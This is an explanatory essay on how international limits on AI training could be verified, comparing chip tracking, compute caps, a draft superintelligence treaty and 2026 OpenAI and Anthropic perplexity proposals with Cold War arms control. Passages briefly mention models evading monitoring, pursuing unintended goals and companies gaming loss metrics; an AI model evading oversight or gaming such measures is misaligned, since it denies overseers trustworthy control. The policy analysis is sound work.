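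The INF Treaty of 1987 needed closer checks because the missiles it banned were mobile and easy to hide. Inspectors visited bases and watched the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles. For 13 years, American inspectors also monitored the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors used a detector to measure neutrons from the warheads. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart without opening them.

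The detector was valuable because it revealed so little else. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but whatever else they see may help their country in a war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that this trade-off explains why rivals so rarely agree to limit arms. The fear of spying is reasonable, since American intelligence agencies used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

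The trade-off between verification and secrecy is worse for AI than it was for missiles. The simplest way to prove that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model is to show an inspector what it is doing, which could reveal a company's best methods or the model itself. The model could then be copied, unlike the missiles that inspectors saw at Votkinsk.

### What inspectors could count

The table lists five things that inspectors could measure, from the most physical to the closest to the actual danger.

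| What they would measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | How much computing a country could do | What the chips are doing, and any chips nobody declared |
| Data centres | Where large amounts of computing happen | Work spread across many smaller sites |
| Power use | Roughly how busy a site is | Whether it is training a model or serving customers |
| Training runs | How much computation went into a model | How capable the model turned out to be |
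| Model tests | Some of what a model can do | Hidden models, and abilities the tests don't find |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends concentrating on chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Only a few factories make the chips, so inspectors could track the chips from the start, whereas a developer may be able to link many ordinary-looking sites into one large training project. Power use is a useful clue to a very large project. Belfield expected that by 2030 the biggest training run might need five gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. But a forbidden run could be much smaller, and many other industries use a lot of electricity.

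Testing a model is the most direct way to measure what governments worry about, but Belfield points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when someone could already steal it. Governments have therefore used the amount of computation in a training run as a rough early guide to danger. The number of missile launchers, which SALT limited, was also a rough guide, since two missiles could differ greatly in accuracy and number of warheads. SALT shows that rivals can agree on an imperfect measure, but also that they then compete on whatever it leaves out.

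### Six layers of verification

The most detailed plan for verifying limits on AI comes from RAND and its partners. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews. It covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, because policing smaller ones would mean intruding on ordinary computer users.

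Verifying limits on AI development involves four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a declared model came from the training its owner described, and that it has the properties the rules require. They also have to account for everything that known data centres are doing, and make sure there are no hidden ones. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks, so if inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a false report but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, it would build a hidden data centre.

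To make this harder, the plan combines six largely independent layers of checks.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features inside chips | Chips keep a secure record of their work | Unsolved technical problems, and some chips may need replacing | Each country must trust the chips' makers |
| Network taps | Devices check the data passing between chips | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware | The taps themselves need protection |
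| Physical sensors | Meters check whether declared work explains a site's activity | Could fit existing chips, but needs research and secure computers for the analysis | Margins of error |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon | Cheats may recruit only loyal staff |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare answers | Could start soon | People may lie well |
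| Intelligence | Each country spies on the other | Already exists | Hard to prove a violation to anyone else |

If three independent layers of verification each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, a violation would escape all three only 12.5% of the time. But layers that depend on the same equipment could fail together. China would also be wary of a system that relied on American chips. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible back doors in chips the company sold in China.

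Baker and colleagues think countries will probably be able to get around the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress. For now, verification would depend mostly on people. The history of biological weapons suggests that people can reveal what satellites miss, but slowly. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but included no inspections, and it secretly expanded its programme. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. A 17-year delay would make an AI agreement worthless. Whistleblowers may be quicker if an agreement protects them, but a Chinese engineer would take an enormous risk by reporting a state project to foreigners, and an American with a security clearance could go to prison.

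### Inspections now or better hardware later

Scher and Thiergart compare verification methods by what a country would have to give up to use them. To learn where chips are, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Alternatively, a chip could prove its rough location by how quickly it answers signals from servers around the world. This would require no visits, but it works only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip.

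Checking that known chips aren't being used for a large training run is harder. One method is to have the data centre keep a register of its work, rerun a sample on computers that both governments trust, and show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. Another is to restrict how much data can flow between groups of chips, because training a large model across many groups requires far more traffic than answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart consider this limit especially promising, since it needs only small changes to existing technology and inspectors would not have to see any code. A third method attaches a tamper-resistant processor to each chip. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

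Researchers who reviewed methods for verifying limits on AI development found that most need years of research. They are still hopeful about an early agreement, because physical access can often replace missing technology. They are right about access, but relying on it would be politically difficult, because Washington and Beijing would have to let each other's inspectors into some of their most closely guarded buildings.

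### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, is a full draft of an agreement that verification methods might enforce. It calls on governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone.

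The draft sets its training limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform in training a model. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Further training of a finished model could use no more than 10²³ FLOP. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would have supervised access to the code and data. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could operate only in monitored buildings.

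These limits are strict. By the draft's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the ban would allow. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 20 times the limit. The draft cites precedents for cutting below existing levels, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

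The draft avoids one of Baruch's mistakes. The United States and China would be the first members of a council that acts only by consensus, and either could veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it, so China would not have to submit to an American majority. But existing models could stay in use, so whichever country had the better ones at the signing would keep them. China could reasonably object to that, and American critics could just as reasonably object that their country was giving up its chance to extend its lead, which the draft lists among its drawbacks. Inspectors would also see far more sensitive material than those at Votkinsk did, because a company's training code is itself a valuable secret.

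Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is currently willing to sign this agreement. They propose working towards it in stages, beginning with confidence-building and openness.

### How long a fixed cap would last

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. If each chip runs at 40% of that rate in practice, a thousand of them would perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and reach 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. The table gives the times for other numbers of chips.

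| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²² FLOP (monitoring) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP (ban) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

The two rules fit together well, because anyone with 16 unmonitored chips would need five years to reach the banned level. A company with 100,000 chips could pass it within hours, so inspectors would have to monitor large sites continuously rather than visit once a year.

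The cap weakens as methods improve. The draft uses a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after one year a run at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that would have needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. After a little more than four years, it would produce one that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap.

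The limit on unmonitored chips weakens at the same rate. After three years, 16 H100s could do in 68 days what used to take them five years. To keep the original protection, governments would have to cut the cap to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP by then and monitor ever smaller groups of chips, eventually including ordinary computers. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

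This is why Scher and colleagues would also ban some AI research, and let their technical body tighten the limits for 30 days without waiting for the council. The research ban is the most troubling part of the draft, because it would restrict what scientists may study and would be hard for inspectors to verify. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough to interview, but that estimate becomes less reassuring as AI systems do more of the research.

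### As manageable as nuclear verification?

Mauricio Baker, who led the RAND study, had earlier compared AI with nuclear arms control in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI agreement could be made no harder than those nuclear negotiators had handled. His argument is limited to AI that needs thousands of specialised chips. The preparations include inventing ways to check chips without exposing secrets and starting early on inspection infrastructure.

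Fujimoto and Benz are more doubtful. They point out that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements, which experts from either country can check against an objective standard. Nobody has an equivalent way to measure whether an AI system will do harm. Researchers who study how models work internally can't yet provide evidence that the whole field would accept.

This contradicts Baker less than it seems to. Checking whether a training run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP means establishing which machines ran and for how long, which is much more like counting silos than judging a model's intentions. Baker and colleagues accept that someone else must work out whether obeying such a rule makes the world safer. Inspectors could correctly confirm that a run stayed under the limit, and the resulting model could still be dangerous.

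Computation used in training may also be the wrong thing to limit. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many laws assume AI advances mainly through larger pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. He thought pretraining might be reaching its limits and that companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI's later figures show pretraining speeding up. But Caputo was right that models also gain abilities in other ways, which a rule about pretraining alone would miss.

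Baker's case is convincing for an agreement on the largest training runs, if governments make the preparations he describes. Much of the necessary hardware did not exist in 2025, and better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed to cheat. Nuclear inspectors had decades to refine their tools while plutonium got no easier to make. Imperfect checks would be enough if they gave the two governments enough confidence to make restraint worthwhile, but the governments would have to reach that confidence while dangerous AI still takes thousands of chips.

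### Limits measured by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting what training achieves instead of how much computation it uses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct next word a 25% chance would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Pachocki thinks that surprising new abilities come mainly from improvements in prediction.

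He wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a specific goal in understanding and monitoring AI. One such goal could be a successor to today's tools for reading a model's written reasoning. He expects further transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, the perplexity would be about 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely options.

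Pachocki also published OpenAI's own results, which showed competitors where the company stood. The Soviet Union was much slower to disclose its missile figures. In the SALT I talks, the Americans supplied the figures for both countries, and the Soviets officially provided their own only for SALT II.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve, but only if developers could show that their safeguards were good enough for the next level. They had suggested a unit for measuring the limits, but not yet the terms of an arms control treaty. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company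 that broke it.

The limit might have to come soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, the models would reach a limit set 0.05 below the current level in less than four months, compared with more than two years at the old rate.

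### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own results and offered to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks of basing a limit on prediction. One is that the measure, which he calls pretraining loss, does not cover reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

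凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese technology report, cites examples of OpenAI models whose loss did not match their ability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend. SALT I had a similar problem because it limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. A cap on computation deals with this problem better than a cap on perplexity because it can cover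 both pretraining and reinforcement learning, as the draft treaty does.

Pachocki had acknowledged that the measure misses advances outside pretraining and that companies' results are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that one reason results are hard to compare is that models read text in fragments called tokens, and Anthropic's models divide a word into more of them. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 12, but one divides it into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their errors per token are 1.2 and 0.8, and the second looks much better. Measuring error per letter would fix this, but the companies would also need to use the same test passages and keep them out of their training data.

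A similar dispute over measurement held up a nuclear limit for years. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, a precedent that the draft AI treaty cites. The Reagan administration later accused Moscow of probably exceeding the cap. Many seismologists replied that the rock under the Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size looked bigger. In 1988 each country measured a test at the other's site, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

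An outside review by the AI Futures Project finds a limit on pre-training perplexity useful but weaker than other ways to slow AI down. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that companies could game the limit, though less easily than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and would make it one part of a larger set of rules. Kaplan also wants several measures, including a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives monitoring and AI's share of development work at least as much weight as model performance.

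Anthropic has started to publish some figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the same kind of access as its own risk staff. These evaluators would resemble the inspectors at Votkinsk, except that Anthropic would choose them, so China would have little reason to trust their reports unless it had a say in the choice.

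The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic is a discussion between companies, and as of 5 December 2026 there was no public sign that the US or Chinese government had proposed a cap on AI. In September, Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared standards on frontier AI, but Trump rejected global regulation two months later.

Americans could also check a perplexity limit more easily than the Chinese could. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so Americans can test how well they predict text, much as satellites could photograph missile silos without permission. The test would be imprecise, because reinforcement learning changes a model's predictions, and it would be possible only after release. The leading American companies keep their models closed, so China would have to take their word or ask to send inspectors.
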